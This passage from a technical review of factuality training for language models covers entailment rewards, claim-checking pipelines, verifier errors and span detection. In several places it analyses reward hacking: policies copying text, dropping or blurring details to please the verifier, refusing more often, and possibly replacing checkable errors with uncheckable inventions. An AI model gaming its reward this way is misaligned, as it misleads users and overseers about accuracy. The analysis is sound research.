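Roit and colleagues also compared their method, on Reddit posts, with an earlier summarizer trained on human preferences. The preference-trained model had an entailment rate of 94.6% and a Q² score of 74.2, about the same as their own supervised model. Their entailment-trained model scored 99.4% and 77.6. This favors feedback about a specific kind of error, although no human ratings support the comparison and the models differed in other ways. The preference-trained model's summaries were also longer, averaging 37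 words compared with 27, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

A summariser can satisfy an entailment model by copying the article, but Roit and colleagues' model hardly did. The average length of copied stretches rose only from about 0.8 to 1.0 words. In more recent experiments on longer answers, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026, *Copying Is Not Grounding*) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied passages, with the share of supported sentences as the reward. Without a drift penalty, the share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and answers shrank from 74 words to 14. With a penalty, copying stayed near its original level, but answers still became shorter and refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%. Roit and colleagues may have avoided copying because XSum summaries rephrase the article heavily and the drift penalty kept the policy close to a model that had learned to do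 the same.

### Dropping details

The lightly regularized model's summaries were 18% shorter than the supervised model's. Roit and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to avoid unsupported details by mentioning fewer details overall.

The reward can favor leaving out a detail even when it is correct. Suppose that correctly naming the place of an arrest lowers the entailment probability from 0.95 to 0.8 because the sentence is longer. Compared with the supervised model, the ideal policy at $\alpha = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the version without the place over the version with it by 4.7. At $\alpha = 0.2$, it multiplies them by 2. Only the drift penalty favors keeping the place, and only if the supervised model would have named it.

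Roit and colleagues examined how the strongly regularized model's summaries of 200 articles changed during training, using checkpoints every 4,000 steps. They picked out 60 cases in which the entailment verdict flipped from one checkpoint to the next, mostly from unsupported to supported, and sorted the changes by hand. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

| Change | Cases out of 60 | Example |
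|---|---|---|
| Dropped a detail | 27 | The suspected crime disappears from a report of two arrests |
| Changed the claim | 16 | An official no longer calls Boko Haram harmless, but denies that it attacked a mosque |
| Became vaguer | 13 | Astronauts who "landed in Florida" have now "returned to Earth" |
| Replaced a person or thing | 8 | A football manager's companion in an outburst changes from one player to another |

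Verdicts most often changed because the policy dropped a detail or made it vaguer, which it can do without finding the correct fact in the article. The core of the sentence usually stayed the same. The strongly regularized model shortened its summaries by only 1.5 words on average, while the lightly regularized one shortened them by four, so omissions may have been more common in the latter.

A summary whose label changed to "supported" may still be inaccurate, because the labels came from the entailment model. In the example of the two arrests, the new version also changes the dead boy's age from three to four.

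Leaving out a detail does little harm when the task is to give an article's main point in one sentence. Accordingly, the raters judged whether a summary contained the main idea and whether it included anything unnecessary, but not whether a useful detail was missing.

The smallest model, T5-Base (220 million parameters), took the strategy much further, raising its entailment rate by writing summaries about half as long as the references. With the same settings, the average summary length of the 770-million-parameter and 11-billion-parameter models changed only slightly. Roit and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A larger policy may be better at satisfying the entailment reward and the drift penalty together. The penalty may also work better when the supervised model is large, because a stronger model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability.

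### The errors that the entailment model passed

The entailment model accepted 94.7% of the lightly regularized model's summaries, but human raters judged them fully supported in only 56.6% of ratings. For the supervised model, the figures were 63.9% and 27.3%. The gap was about 37 points before training and 38 after, and it was 43 and 44 points for the other two models in the table. These gaps are approximate because people rated 100 articles, while the entailment model was run on the whole test set. They suggest that training removed most of the errors the entailment model could detect and left the rest largely in place.

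Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries from the lightly regularized model that a majority of raters had found unsupported. Of these, 28 had a local addition, usually a name, number, place or job title that the article didn't contain. Five contradicted the article and another five had major hallucinations. In one case, the summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He had been an ambassador, but the article mentioned him without giving his job.

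The entailment model accepted most of the 28 local additions. Roit and colleagues suspect that it sometimes relied on facts learned in training instead of the article. Another possible reason, given in *TRUE*, is that a classifier judging a whole text at once may miss an error in a small part of it.

When the classifier gives the same score to a summary with the job title and one without it, the reward doesn't favour the second. The drift penalty then preserves the preference of the supervised model, which learned from XSum to add such details. Roit and colleagues conclude that their training can't correct factual errors that the entailment reward doesn't detect. The same limit applies to training with any verifier that misses errors.

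Roit and colleagues expected better entailment models to help. *TRUE* had tested the one they used on two sets of XSum summaries that people had checked. Given a random supported summary and a random unsupported one, the classifier scores the supported one higher about 78% of the time in the larger set and 84% in the smaller, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the shortfall comes from errors in the human labels, since a manual check across all the datasets found that 10 of 100 randomly chosen labels were wrong.

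Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, trained a classifier of the same size on 1.4 million machine-written summaries that a much larger model had labeled. This raised the figure for the smaller XSum set from 83.8% to 89.4%, but for the larger set only from 77.9% to 78.1%. *TRUE* also averaged the scores of the entailment model, SummaC and Q². On the larger set, this average reached 76.6%, slightly worse than the entailment model alone, but it did better than that model on most other datasets.

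*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) trained summarizers on preferences derived from several factuality metrics. It reports that the AlignScore of BART, an older summarization model, rose by 24.7 points on XSum. AlignScore is itself an automatic metric, so the gain doesn't show how many of the remaining errors a human reader would find.

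## How does a system decide which claims are false?

Most systems now check claims automatically, because people are too slow and expensive to check every answer that training produces. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports that paying freelancers to check short biographies against Wikipedia cost about $4 per biography. An automatic pipeline does the same job in five steps. A language model splits the answer into claims, then rewrites each claim to make sense on its own. A search program retrieves evidence, a model judges each claim against that evidence, and the pipeline counts the verdicts.

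Unlike Roit and colleagues' entailment model, a pipeline checks a wrong job title or date separately from the rest of the text. But it has more steps that can fail, and training uses its results even when they are wrong.

### The Turing answer, claim by claim

The forty-word biography of Turing could split into eight claims:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Alan Turing was born in London | Supported |
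| Alan Turing was born in 1911 | Not supported |
| Alan Turing studied mathematics | Supported |
| Alan Turing studied at King's College, Cambridge | Supported |
| Alan Turing described an abstract machine for carrying out computations | Supported |
| Alan Turing's description of this machine dates from 1936 | Supported |
| Alan Turing helped break German ciphers during the Second World War | Supported |
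| Alan Turing worked at Bletchley Park during the Second World War | Supported |

The rewriting step replaces "he" with Turing's name. The search finds pages that give his birth year as 1912, so the verifier rejects the second claim. With $\mathcal{A}_y$ for the list of claims in answer $y$ and $\mathcal{C}$ for the source of evidence, Min and colleagues define the score of the answer as

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{C} \text{ supports } a].$$

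Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, which here is 7/8, or 0.875. Evaluation needs only this number, but fine-grained training needs the verdict on each claim.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore's formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. Human annotators found that Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the claims in biographies written by ChatGPT.

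Min and colleagues then automated the check. Their program retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true or false. The best versions came within two points of the human scores, but these scores are averages, so misses and false alarms cancel out. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, 42.5% of claims were supported, so tossing a coin for every claim would give a score of about 50%, only 7.5 points off. A small error in the average is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts, which training needs, are correct.

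SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, made the method usable beyond biographies. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), which compares several such pipelines, SAFE searches the web for each claim instead of relying on a fixed source. FActScore could leave "he" in a claim because the Wikipedia article to check was already given, but a web search for "he studied mathematics" doesn't specify who "he" is. SAFE therefore has a model replace vague references with specific ones, then check whether each claim is relevant to the question.

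In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found faults in both systems. SAFE's relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. SAFE also extracted statements that nobody needs to check, such as "3.2 is a number". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and skips opinions, advice and fiction. Its extraction model receives the neighboring sentences, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step.

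Three raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. But they were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which favored VeriScore. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time, and that check might have removed some of the trivial claims.

VeriScore defines a claim more broadly than FActScore does, as one event or state with any time and place needed to identify it, so "Alan Turing was born in London in 1911" can count as one claim. If each sentence of the Turing answer becomes one claim, precision falls from 0.875 to 0.75, although the answer hasn't changed.

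Like SAFE, VeriScore combines precision $P$ with a measure of how much the answer contains:

$$R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$S$ is the number of supported claims, and $K$ is the median number of claims that the tested models made on that kind of task. For biographies $K$ was 26, so the Turing answer, with three supported claims, would score only 0.20. VeriScore was still in use in 2026, when *Only Say What You Know*, a paper on making long answers more factual, ran it with GPT-5.

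### Annotators trained to judge sentences

A trained annotator model can judge sentences directly, without splitting them into claims. In *ANAH-v2*, Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024) built one with 7 billion parameters. It receives the question, one sentence of the answer and a reference document, so it doesn't need to search. It first checks whether the sentence states a fact. If so, the annotator copies out the relevant parts of the document and then labels the sentence correct, contradictory or unverifiable.

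The researchers started with about 12,000 sentences whose labels people had checked. The annotator then labeled sentences written by more models and on more topics. It judged each sentence several times, kept the most common verdict, and was trained on the results. After two rounds the dataset had 822,520 sentences, and the annotator's accuracy on a test set had risen from 84.85% to 89.55%, compared with 86.97% for GPT-4. GPT-4 drafted the labels that people checked, and people tended not to change them, so if anything the test may have favored GPT-4.

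A system that judges sentences with about 90% accuracy will give about one wrong verdict in a ten-sentence answer. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, and a single verdict on such a sentence can't show which claims are supported.

### Claims omitted, altered or split badly

A claim that the pipeline doesn't extract gets no verdict. If an extractor skipped the first sentence of the Turing answer, the remaining six claims would give a perfect score, and training would receive no signal about the year. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model to extract and judge all claims at once. A manual check of 21 answers found omitted claims in about 29% of them. In half of those, the model had extracted claims only from the last few sentences.

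Extraction can be much more reliable than this. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers, mostly on encyclopedic subjects. Three claims were missing and one misstated the answer. *VetScore* (2026), a system for veterinary questions, had faults in 11 of 120 text segments, mostly minor ones, and correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006.

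The most common fault in *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a checker for medical answers, was splitting too finely. Of 50 sets of claims from its small extraction model, 12 contained redundant claims. In an example from Song and colleagues, SAFE split one phrase into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. An error about the museum would count several times.

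Eight of the 50 medical sets had the opposite fault and left several facts in one claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that verifiers often accept such a claim when the evidence supports only part of it. For example, a verifier might accept a claim that gives the wrong year for Turing's birth because a page confirms that he was born in London, as the claim also states.

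Three of the 50 sets contained a claim that wasn't in the answer. An extractor can also correct a mistake without being instructed to. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that the score becomes misleadingly high if the extractor changes a wrong birth date into the right one. In the Turing answer, an extractor might write the correct year, "1912", and the verifier would approve a claim that isn't in the text.

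Splitting doesn't always improve the verdict either. In *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of small fact-checking models, splitting claims into smaller facts left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged and cost two to four times as much. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised F1 by about 6 points on one dataset when each part of a claim had its own evidence. On another dataset, splitting without matching evidence lowered it by almost 7 points. These experiments measured verdicts on the original claim, not how well splitting locates an error.

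### Claims that lose their context

Of the 410 claims in the manual check above, 13 (3.2%) were correct but impossible to understand without the surrounding text. "He described an abstract machine in 1936" has this problem. A search for it may return pages about somebody else, so the verifier may reject the claim for lack of evidence.

Replacing the pronoun solves this case, but some meaning depends on how facts connect. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation doesn't show that one strengthened the other, so a pipeline that checks only those two facts never tests the connection between them.

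*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this as a conflict between isolating a fact and restoring its context. Adding too much context can also cause errors. If the extractor turned the second sentence of the Turing answer into "Alan Turing, born in 1911, studied mathematics", the claim would be judged false because of the wrong year, even though the original statement was correct.

### Evidence that the search doesn't find

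A verifier can reject a true claim because the search found nothing useful. In Song and colleagues' tests, the top search result supported or contradicted the claim only 35.6% of the time, and the tenth result 13.3%. Human annotators make this mistake too. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 claims their annotators marked as unsupported and found that three were marked incorrectly, typically because the information wasn't on the person's own Wikipedia page. For example, Wikipedia's article on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but the article on Arbore doesn't mention the job.

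The choice of source affects how many claims a system rejects more than how many it approves. *FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to be factual, replaced Google Search with Wikipedia in SAFE. The two versions' counts per answer had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims but 0.82 for unsupported ones.

Tests that supply the right evidence overstate how accurate verifiers are in use. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) ran the same fact-checker on evidence that annotators had selected and on full collections that it had to search. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections. On Wikipedia, the loss came from claims that annotators had labeled as lacking enough information. Some of these labels may be wrong because the annotators hadn't seen evidence that the search found.

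Search can also return text that is on the right subject but doesn't settle the claim. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) tested small verifiers on 54 scientific claims for which people had confirmed that the evidence was insufficient. The best verifier labeled the evidence insufficient for 69% of the claims, and labeled 14% supported and 17% refuted. It had been trained partly on evidence that was close to the subject but inconclusive. Another verifier, trained with placeholder text in place of missing evidence, labeled none of the claims correctly and labeled 87% supported.

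### Verdicts that follow the verifier's own beliefs

The verifier is a language model, so it can judge claims using only what it learned in training. Min and colleagues tested how accurate those judgments are. Without Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT estimated InstructGPT's factual precision at 82.1%, while people found it to be 42.5%. With passages, ChatGPT's estimate was 47.6%, and most of its remaining errors were unsupported claims that it accepted.

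Larger models now recall facts better. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) scored models out of 100 on how well they separated true claims from false ones across nine datasets. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 69.1 from memory and 76.5 with retrieved evidence, while GPT-4.1 scored 84.0 from memory alone. Training with a verifier that has good recall is still risky, because if the verifier and the policy learned the same false birth year from the same web pages, the verifier is likely to approve it whenever the evidence is unclear.

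A model's beliefs can also influence which evidence the verifier receives. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied a fact-checker that first writes an imaginary article about the claim and uses it to search for evidence. They asked the model for supporting, refuting or neutral articles, and about half of the evidence retrieved with each version was unique to that version. The model sometimes refused to write in support of claims it believed to be false. The final verdicts still stayed fairly stable.

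A model may be especially lenient with its own output. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 judged 33.7% of the facts it had added to a knowledge graph to be fully faithful, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted 14.13% of the same facts. The two models differ in ability, so not all of the gap is favoritism, but Qwen also judged its own additions more leniently than DeepSeek did. Knowledge graphs are very different from ordinary prose, so the size of the effect may differ there.

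Rajendhran and colleagues manually checked 401 claims from ordinary answers and found a rough error rate of 8.5% for the verdicts, measured against the evidence the model had. About 76% of the errors were misses. If errors were independent, only about one in six answers with 20 claims would have every verdict correct. Retrieval failures add further errors, since a verdict can follow the evidence and still be false.

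Disagreement among human judges limits how precisely anyone can measure this. Song and colleagues had three people judge the same 50 claims against the same search results, and all three agreed on 82% of them. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a test of long answers in conversations, reports somewhat lower agreement among three experts, with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

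### Contradicted or merely unsupported

"Not supported" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it leaves open. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) distinguishes the two. A claim is supported if the search results confirm all of it, and contradicted if they conflict with some part and nothing confirms that part. It is inconclusive if some part has no evidence, or has evidence on both sides. A single web page that repeats the wrong birth year could therefore change the verdict on "Turing was born in 1911" from contradicted to inconclusive.

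Song and colleagues had people sort 320 claims by model-written answers in this way:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42.2% |

Training would penalize 144 of these claims if it penalized every unsupported claim, but only nine if it penalized just the contradicted ones. VeriScore merges unsupported and contradicted claims because contradictions were so rare, and ANAH-v2 also counts both as hallucinations.

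Nobody knows how many of the 135 inconclusive claims were true. Song and colleagues looked further into 15 of them. Reading the full web page confirmed one, two were too vague to check, and more searching turned up weak evidence against another. The other 11 remained unresolved. Elsewhere, they examined an unsupported claim that Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. The search results never mentioned the two together, as would be expected whether or not the claim is true.

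Penalizing all unsupported claims therefore discourages true but obscure statements along with invented ones, and the policy learns to write what a search engine can easily confirm. Penalizing only contradicted claims misses many inventions, because no source contradicts them. If the Turing answer gave him a fictitious prize, a search would probably find no page denying it. A policy could then avoid penalties by replacing wrong details that are easy to check with details that nobody can check.

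How much the choice matters depends on the subject and the source. Of the 30 unsupported biography claims that Min and colleagues reviewed, 13 conflicted directly with a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven, such as a film missing from an actor's article, were absent from pages that should have mentioned them if they were true, and Min and colleagues counted these as contradictions too. That inference is reasonable when the source is fairly complete, as an actor's list of films may be, but not when the source is a few search snippets.

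### The cost of checking an answer

Rajendhran and colleagues found that for a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore calls the extraction model 14 times, searches Google 23 times and calls the verifier 23 times. This takes about 100 seconds. Using commercial models, Song and colleagues spent $1,038 on 400 answers, or about $2.60 each, which is not far below the $4 per answer that Min and colleagues paid people. Song and colleagues then trained smaller open models to do the same work more cheaply.

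At two minutes each, checking the 80,000 or so answers from Wu and colleagues' training one after another would take 111 days.

VeriFastScore, a model by Rajendhran and colleagues, reduces the number of calls by searching once for each sentence and then listing all claims and verdicts in a single pass. Its average time per answer is about 23 seconds instead of 104, although Rajendhran and colleagues report an overall speed-up of 6.6-fold. However, it missed 15% of the claims that VeriScore extracted. It gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% and a different one on 17.6%. Rajendhran and colleagues still considered it too slow for reinforcement learning. They tried a version that produced only a score, but its accuracy on new answers was 45%.

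In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) kept VeriScore's separate steps but ran the work within each step in parallel. Their system sends all of an answer's sentences to the extraction model at once, searches for evidence on many claims at the same time, and then sends all the claims to the verifier together. Several copies of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, share the work. Checking an answer takes less than 5 seconds on average, compared with 2 minutes for the original VeriScore. Each answer still needs dozens of model calls and searches, and the speedup comes from running them at once on more hardware.

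## How precisely can an error be located in the text?

After a verifier rejects a claim, it still has to find the words that made the claim false. This is easy for "Alan Turing was born in London in 1911", because changing "1911" to "1912" makes the sentence true. Many errors are harder to locate, even for a careful reader.

### Errors with no obvious location

Suppose an answer states that Alan Turing supervised Alonzo Church's doctorate, when in fact Church supervised Turing's. Both names are correct, and only the relation between them is false. An editor could correct the sentence by swapping the names or rewriting the verb, so either the names or the verb could count as the wrong part.

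RAGTruth is a dataset of model answers in which people marked the errors. One answer compares two American employment laws, the FEHA and the ADA. According to the supplied passage, the ADA applies to private employers with four to fifteen employees and the FEHA affects more. The answer gives "four to fifteen" for the FEHA and "twenty or more" for the ADA. Annotators marked about 30 words, including the names of both laws. Yamada and Arase (2026) use the same answer to explain their task in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, where an ideal detector would mark only "twenty". That would leave the mistake about the FEHA unmarked.

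False causal links can be even harder to locate. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, compare "John missed the train and arrived late" with "John arrived late and missed the train". The two sentences use the same words, but the order reverses the implied cause and effect. If only one is true, the error in the other can't be traced to any single word.

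An omission has no location in the text. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) studies answers that a model writes after calling an outside tool, such as a search engine or a database. If a user asks for all upcoming events and the tool returns two, an answer that lists only one is incomplete, though every word of it may be true. Ivanov and colleagues therefore label omissions for the whole answer, as Wu and colleagues did with missing information.

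Finally, a false claim can depend on two sentences, and the error can be in either one. Turing went to Cambridge in 1931 and graduated in 1934. The answer "Turing went to Cambridge in 1931. He graduated two years later" implies that he graduated in 1933, and the wrong word is "two", in the second sentence. The answer "Turing went to Cambridge in 1930. He graduated three years later" implies the same false claim, but the wrong word is "1930", in the first sentence. If a pipeline keeps only the claim "Turing graduated in 1933", it can't locate the error without going back to the answer.

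### Asking about one relation at a time

Cattan and colleagues try to reduce the ambiguity by breaking sentences into smaller pieces than claims. In their method, QASemConsistency, a program called a parser goes through each verb, and each noun that describes an event, and writes a short question and answer for every participant or circumstance. The first sentence of the Turing biography would give pairs like these:

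- Who was born? Alan Turing
- Where was someone born? In London
- When was someone born? In 1911

Only the last pair is false. The questions use "someone" and "something" instead of repeating details from the answer, so a mistake in one detail doesn't make the other pairs false.

One example is a news summary about a man "who died of measles", which adds that an examination failed to establish how he got the illness. The original article confirms that he had measles but says the cause of death was still unknown. In an earlier dataset called CLIFF, annotators had highlighted only "how he got the illness". That phrase is wrong about the examination, which had tried to find the cause of death, but it also implies that he had the illness, which is true. Separate questions can record both verdicts and also expose the unsupported claim that he died of measles, which the highlighting had missed.

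Cattan and colleagues tested the method with people by collecting verdicts on 3,098 question-answer pairs from news summaries, biographies and answers by AI search engines. Three trained crowd workers checked each text in two steps. They first judged whether the source mentioned or implied each answer, such as "in London". If it didn't, every pair with that answer automatically counted as unsupported. They then judged the remaining pairs, grouped by the verb or noun the questions were about. The majority verdict became the label.

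Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72 for the news summaries, about 0.78 for the biographies and 0.67 for the search answers. Agreement on the earlier highlighting in CLIFF, which supplied the news summaries, was only 0.35. In another dataset, agreement on whole sentences was 0.58.

Smaller units probably help, but they don't explain the whole difference in agreement. The parser had already set the units, so workers never had to decide where an error began or ended, which is where Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed. Cattan and colleagues also trained their workers and gave them personal feedback. When workers agreed in the first step that a name was missing from the source, that could settle several pairs at once.

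The questions also helped people notice errors. Of the 74 news summaries, 10 had no marked error in CLIFF but at least one unsupported pair in the new annotations. On review, Cattan and colleagues found that seven did contain errors, two were open to interpretation and one was a mistake by their workers. In one summary, the United States suspended talks meant "to broker" a ceasefire in Syria, while the article said the talks were meant "to sustain" one.

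Verdicts often differed even within a single event: for 27% of the verbs and event nouns, some pairs were supported and others weren't.

### Where the questions fall short

The parser also makes mistakes. Its F1 score on human-written question-answer pairs was 75.9 for verbs and 72.4 for nouns, even with a lenient rule for matching answers. It doesn't separate adjectives from nouns, so if an answer mentions "John's blue car" and the car is red, the method rejects the whole phrase, although only "blue" is wrong. It also doesn't test relations between events, so it treats the two sentences about John and the train as equivalent.

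Splitting a sentence into question-answer pairs can even hide a wrong relation. "Turing supervised Church" becomes "Who supervised someone? Turing" and "Who did someone supervise? Church". If the source also mentions that Turing supervised Robin Gandy and that Oswald Veblen supervised Church, each pair is true on its own even though the original sentence is false. Workers could avoid this mistake because they saw the original sentence, but the automatic classifiers that Cattan and colleagues tested were given only the source and the pair.

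Those classifiers scored well below human agreement. The scores are for balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of supported pairs that a classifier accepts and the percentage of unsupported pairs that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

| Classifier | News summaries | Biographies | Search answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE (11 billion parameters) | 61.4 | 72.5 | 68.5 |
| MiniCheck (770 million) | 70.4 | 78.0 | 76.3 |
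| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 82.4 | 79.2 |

TRUE, the entailment model that Roit and colleagues used as their reward, was weakest on the news summaries, which come from the same BBC dataset as their articles. Part of the problem is the cutoff between "supported" and "unsupported", because TRUE scores 72.1 on those summaries under another measure that considers every possible cutoff. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

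Rewriting the question-answer pairs as ordinary statements, such as "John ate something", made another model's verdicts 3 to 6 points less accurate. Cattan and colleagues suggest that the question word helps the classifier by showing which relation to check. However, a small language model did the rewriting and may have introduced errors.

### How span detectors work

A span detector marks wrong passages directly in the answer, without first breaking it into claims. It is usually either a classifier or a language model. The classifier reads the source and the answer and labels each token right or wrong, and neighboring wrong tokens form a span. The language model lists the wrong passages, either after training on marked examples or from a prompt alone.

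Benchmarks compare a detector's marks with those of annotators. If $P$ is the set of words that the detector marked and $G$ is the set that the annotators marked, the two usual measures are

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}}.$$

IoU (intersection over union) is the number of words marked in both the prediction and the reference, divided by the number marked in either. F1 combines precision (the share of marked words that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong words that are marked). *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) points out that IoU and F1 always rank two attempts at the same text in the same order.

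Some benchmarks use IoU differently. They treat a span as found only if its overlap with an annotated span exceeds a threshold, and then calculate F1 by counting whole spans. Ivanov and colleagues set the threshold at 0.75. The effect is easy to see if an annotator marks "in 1911" in the Turing sentence:

| The detector marks | IoU | Word-level F1 | Found at a threshold of 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|
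| "in 1911" | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| "London in 1911" | 0.67 | 0.80 | No |
| "1911" | 0.50 | 0.67 | No |
| The whole sentence | 0.25 | 0.40 | No |

Marking only "1911" is the most precise answer, but it scores worse than marking "London" as well, because the annotator included "in". When the threshold is applied, marking only "1911" counts as both a miss and a false alarm. A low span score can therefore mean that the detector found the error but marked different boundaries from the annotator. Scores from benchmarks with different rules aren't comparable.

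### Span detection in 2026

The ToolHACE dataset contains 48,741 answers based on the output of tools. Ivanov and colleagues created most of the errors artificially by changing a value in the tool's output so that the answer contradicted it, deleting a value so that the answer had no support, or adding an offer to do something that no available tool could do. Each edit determined which words counted as wrong, so nobody had to choose the boundaries. Ten people checked 500 examples and agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the type of error.

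The best detector was Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, after training on ToolHACE's own examples. Ivanov and colleagues report a span F1 of 79.28 in their discussion and 78.95 in their table of results. The same model did much worse when it learned from other datasets:

| Training data for Qwen3.5-2B | Span F1 | F1 for whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| ToolHACE | 78.95 | 95.40 |
| Glaive (other tool conversations, artificial errors) | 47.26 | 55.96 |
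| RAGTruth (answers from supplied documents) | 44.28 | 72.00 |
| PsiloQA (questions about Wikipedia) | 44.04 | 55.73 |
| HAD (many kinds of text) | 34.29 | 65.47 |

The last column measures how well each model classifies whole answers as correct or as containing a particular type of error. Noticing an error and locating it are different skills. ModernBERT-large (93.6), a token classifier trained on ToolHACE, classified answers about as well as a Qwen model with 800 million parameters (93.4), but its span F1 was 64.7, compared with 76.1 for the Qwen model.

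Kimi 2.6, a much larger model that received only instructions, had a span F1 of 67.8, well above that of any detector trained on other data. A general model may therefore be the safer choice when no training examples match the task.

The span scores also somewhat overstate how well the model locates errors, because Ivanov and colleagues calculated them only on answers where the model had correctly identified the type of error, which excludes errors it missed or misclassified. And because each artificial error has a definite location, the benchmark contains few of the ambiguous cases described above. Omissions have no span score. Ivanov and colleagues' table lists an F1 of 93.3 for the trained Qwen3.5-2B at recognizing omissions in whole answers, although they describe its performance on omissions as weak in the discussion.

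Scores are lower on errors that people marked by hand. Huang and Lane combined six such datasets into a benchmark of 6,461 examples, covering question answering, biographies, summaries, translations and descriptions of data. They measured F1 over tokens, with no threshold for overlap. A language model trained on RAGTruth had the best average over the six tasks, 0.518. GPT-5-mini, prompted to find errors, scored 0.425 without reasoning and 0.498 when allowed to reason before answering.

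Scores vary widely around these averages. The RAGTruth-trained model scored 0.835 on RAGTruth's own summaries but 0.357 on an older set of summaries. Huang and Lane found that trained detectors tend to mark as much text as was marked in their training examples. In the PsiloQA detector's training data, 96% of examples contain an error, and the detector marks far too much text when errors are rare. Its F1 on questions with supplied passages was only 0.072. This could become a problem in reinforcement learning, because the policy's errors become rarer as it improves, and a detector trained mostly on examples with errors would raise more false alarms.

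GPT-5-mini's score rises from 0.498 to 0.691 if it only has to identify the right sentences. Part of this gain is automatic, because an error makes a larger share of sentences wrong than of tokens. But the gain also shows that much of the difficulty is in finding where an error starts and ends. GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 74.9% of the 10,066 spans that people had marked, which is a lenient measure because an overlap of even one word counted. It added 23 words on average when it marked too much and left out 31 when it marked too little.

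Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 examine the other 2,524 spans. It attributed 64% of them to faulty human labels, such as marks on text that the source supports. Nobody checked these judgments by hand, and a language model may agree too readily with another model from the same company. But if the judgments are even roughly right, about one in six of the human marks in the benchmark is doubtful, which limits how high any detector can score.

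### Looking for each word in the source

Yamada and Arase use a detector that also shows which part of the source it relied on. It hides one token of the answer at a time and searches the source text for the token that best fits the gap. If nothing fits well, it marks the hidden token as a hallucination. The detector's model has only 400 million parameters, but it must process the source and the answer again for every token.

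The detector finds invented details much better than contradictions. On RAGTruth's questions, it found about 88% of the text that people had marked as clearly invented, but only 14% of the text that clearly contradicted the source. For summaries, the figures were 50% and 17%. A contradiction usually resembles something in the source, which the detector wrongly counts as support, while an invented detail has no counterpart there.

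In one example, an answer says that an association of pharmacists "urged" laws against taking part in executions, while the source says it opposed such laws. The detector matched "urged" with "oppose", the evidence a reader would need to see the error, but it accepted "urged" because the match was so close, and so failed to detect that the answer had reversed the association's position.

This weakness is less visible in the overall scores because contradictions make up only about 7% of the marked text in the questions. Overall recall on the questions was 82.7%, the highest of the four methods that Yamada and Arase compared. Precision was 40.9%, so most of the text the method flagged was correct. LettuceDetect, a token classifier trained on the same data, found less of the hallucinated text but had a higher F1 (64.4 compared with 54.8).

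The detector marks a word only if it has marked every token in it, which may add to the problem. If a model writes "1911" as the tokens "19" and "11" and the source has "1912", the detector could easily match the "19" to the source and leave the whole year unmarked.

### From a claim back to the words

Methods that verify claims have to map each verdict back to the answer. RLFH, a training method that Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, matches each claim to its sentence by their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps.

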